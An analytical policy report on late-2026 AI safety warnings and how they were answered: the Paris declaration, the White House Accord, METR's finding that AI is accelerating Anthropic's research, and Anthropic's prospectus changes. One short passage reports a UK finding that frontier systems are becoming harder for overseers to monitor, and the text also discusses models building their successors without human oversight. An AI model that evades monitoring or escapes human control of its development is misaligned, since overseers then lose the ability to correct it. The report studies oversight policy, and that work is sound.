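In a declaration made in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, joined by video.

Both pledges in the Paris declaration match requests in the September call, and Stubb was involved in both documents. The declaration is the best example from these months of a specific request followed by a matching promise, though it is still only a promise. Companies already tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Sharing warnings would be a bigger change, because companies have so far decided for themselves what to disclose. Nobody can judge that pledge until another serious incident occurs and outsiders can see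 whom the company told and how quickly.

In the US, by contrast, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

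The accord is voluntary, but it has named companies, tasks with deadlines and a government checking on them, none of which the UN panel or METR can arrange. However, the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor could start work without knowing which controls a company should have.

The accord came eight days after the UN brief and the states' call, both dated 21 September, and seventeen days after Amodei's essay. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, which is much closer to the accord's content than anything the UN panel wrote. His essay is therefore a more plausible influence than the brief or the call, though it came from a chief executive asking for oversight of his own industry, not from a warning-only body. METR's November reports came too late to affect the accord. They might have encouraged the White House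 to set early deadlines, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### What METR found in November

METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November. One reviewed part of the company's 186-page August risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests and Anthropic could no longer use them to measure how much better a new model was.

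METR's two main findings were that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe and that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because models are supposed to cross such a threshold before the danger becomes serious.

The threshold concerns how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for meeting it. First, the company must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the speedup comes from automated research and not just from more computing power or other resources.

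The second report examined both points. Most of METR's team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade. According to Brinsa, the team members would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main analysis found that since October 2025, scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

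METR's baseline also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. If the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. But if Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year without much help from AI, the ratio under its own policy would be about 1.6. The benchmark evidence therefore makes a crossing plausible but does not establish it. METR's judgement also rested on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

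METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another reported trying many more ideas because AI could implement an experiment that used to take a day or two of work.

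### Why a factor of two is a late alarm

Cotra argues that if AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must be giving researchers a much larger boost than that. Progress comes partly from training models on more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to account for half of it, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for total progress to double (½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2). If methods used to account for two-thirds, they must arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

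Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, multiplying the work alone by *x* multiplies the rate of discovery by only √*x*. Discovering methods 2 to 3 times as fast would then require 4 to 9 times as much work. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the new pace would require even more. Cotra's rough guess is therefore 10 times as much work.

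Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, so the match may be a coincidence. Cotra had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report. Although the factor of 10 is very uncertain, a company whose alarm goes off only when total progress has doubled will already have automated a large part of its research by then.

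Cotra also warns that the effect could compound, with each model speeding up work on the next, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon do so.

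### How people received the findings

The Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani contrasted Anthropic's faster progress with Amodei's call for a slowdown. It reported METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, and explained several of METR's caveats. It did not mention that METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

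Specialists disagreed about how much of the report was new. Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he pointed out that six weeks earlier, in the documentation for another model, Anthropic had itself estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's figure was higher and came from outsiders. Many people changed their forecasts after reading it, but forecasters were not the people whose conduct mattered most.

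Mowshowitz also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena would give METR's warning some legal force and let Congress read the redacted material without revealing the company's secrets to its competitors.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it made its most important statements in its prospectus. On 2 November, three days before METR published, it amended the prospectus to say that the company might soon meet the threshold at which AI significantly accelerates research and development, but had not determined that any current model exceeded it. Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and was considering a policy change to preserve human control, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026).

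Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to measure.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again and announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Together they leave METR's point about the July models unanswered, because Anthropic did not accept that it had already met the threshold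 in the summer.

The change from "might soon" to "have" within eight days looks like a response to METR. Anthropic might have made the change anyway, since its first amendment, on 2 November, already moved in that direction. But that amendment could also have been a response to METR, which had finished its assessment on 29 October. Anthropic must have read the findings before publication to redact them.

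Securities law probably mattered too. Investors can sue over a prospectus that misleads them about something important. Once METR had publicly estimated that progress had doubled, a prospectus that still described the threshold as some way off would have been risky. If so, METR's warning worked because investors could sue, even though METR had no legal rights of its own. But Anthropic also had its own data and a new model to assess, so it is hard to say how much of the change METR caused.

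The effect on conduct is less visible. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within days of METR's reports. It had revised its policy four times between February and July, so it can make changes quickly when it wants to. It had said it was considering another, but a month after the reports it had not made one. Its online list of policy versions, last updated on 2 December, still shows version 3.4 of 8 July as current.

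There was also little reason to expect a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. On that reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not automate its own research. METR did not ask for a halt in its main findings, and doing so would have meant asking the company to give up its main business plan.

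METR had got a clearer response in the spring, when it criticised the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR then updated its review to account for changes it said it expected in the public version of the report. Rewriting an argument takes a company very little work, and METR had told Anthropic exactly what was wrong with it.

### Britain's warning about monitoring

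In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that overseers are finding it harder to track what frontier systems are doing. The report is only days old, and no British regulator has a duty to follow it up. Any substantial response will probably depend on whether the government makes testing compulsory, which the AI minister left open in August.

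The European Commission had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the same trend in the autumn. If either company improves its monitoring in the coming months, the British institute will be one of several possible causes. The Commission's questions would deserve more of the credit because it can demand an answer.

### Comparing the warnings

| Warning | Addressee | Requested action | Reply | Observable change by 5 December |
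|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, July | All governments | None; the mandate is non-prescriptive | General support from the Secretary-General | None clearly due to the report |
| UN panel, September | All governments, and indirectly AI developers | None, but examples from other industries | Nobody has to reply | None clearly due to the brief |
| Call by 20 countries and the European Commission, September | Companies, governments and UN members | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, and exploring a new institution | Partly matching pledges in Paris | A declaration, as yet untested |
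| METR, November | Anthropic, governments and the public | None in the main findings | Partial agreement | Anthropic declared its threshold met, but had not changed its policy |

The table leaves out the British report because it is too recent to judge. Among the others, only the governments asked for anything specific, and the Paris declaration partly met their requests. This fits the evidence from drug safety that people respond more to a warning if it tells them what to do. But governments also have more influence than a panel of scientists, so the comparison doesn't show how much a specific request helps.

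METR got the most specific response, a change in a legal document on the subject it had investigated. It had better evidence than the other bodies and only one company to address. The change was an acknowledgement, which Anthropic could make without slowing its research.

### What a few months can show

It is too early to judge any of these warnings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be effective or useless. Within a month, an effective warning has a 20% chance of producing a visible change, and other pressures have a 60% chance of producing a similar change anyway. Observers would then see a change 68% of the time after an effective warning and 60% of the time after a useless one. Seeing a change would raise the probability that the warning was effective from 50% to only 53%, and seeing none would lower it to 44%.

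Waiting longer is of limited help because other pressures continue too. A more specific request would help a lot. If the warning had asked for a change that other pressures had only a 5% chance of producing, seeing that change would raise the probability to 83%. The UN panel's mandate therefore makes its influence both weak and hard to detect, since almost any new AI policy could count as a response to a warning that safeguards are falling behind.

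Some of the promises will soon be easier to check. Each of the six companies in the White House Accord is due to have an outside auditor by 1 January. If METR's findings affect how Anthropic works, the change will most likely show in the next version of the company's scaling policy. A rule about which parts of its own successor Claude may build without a person's approval would be a change in conduct that METR's team inside the company could check.
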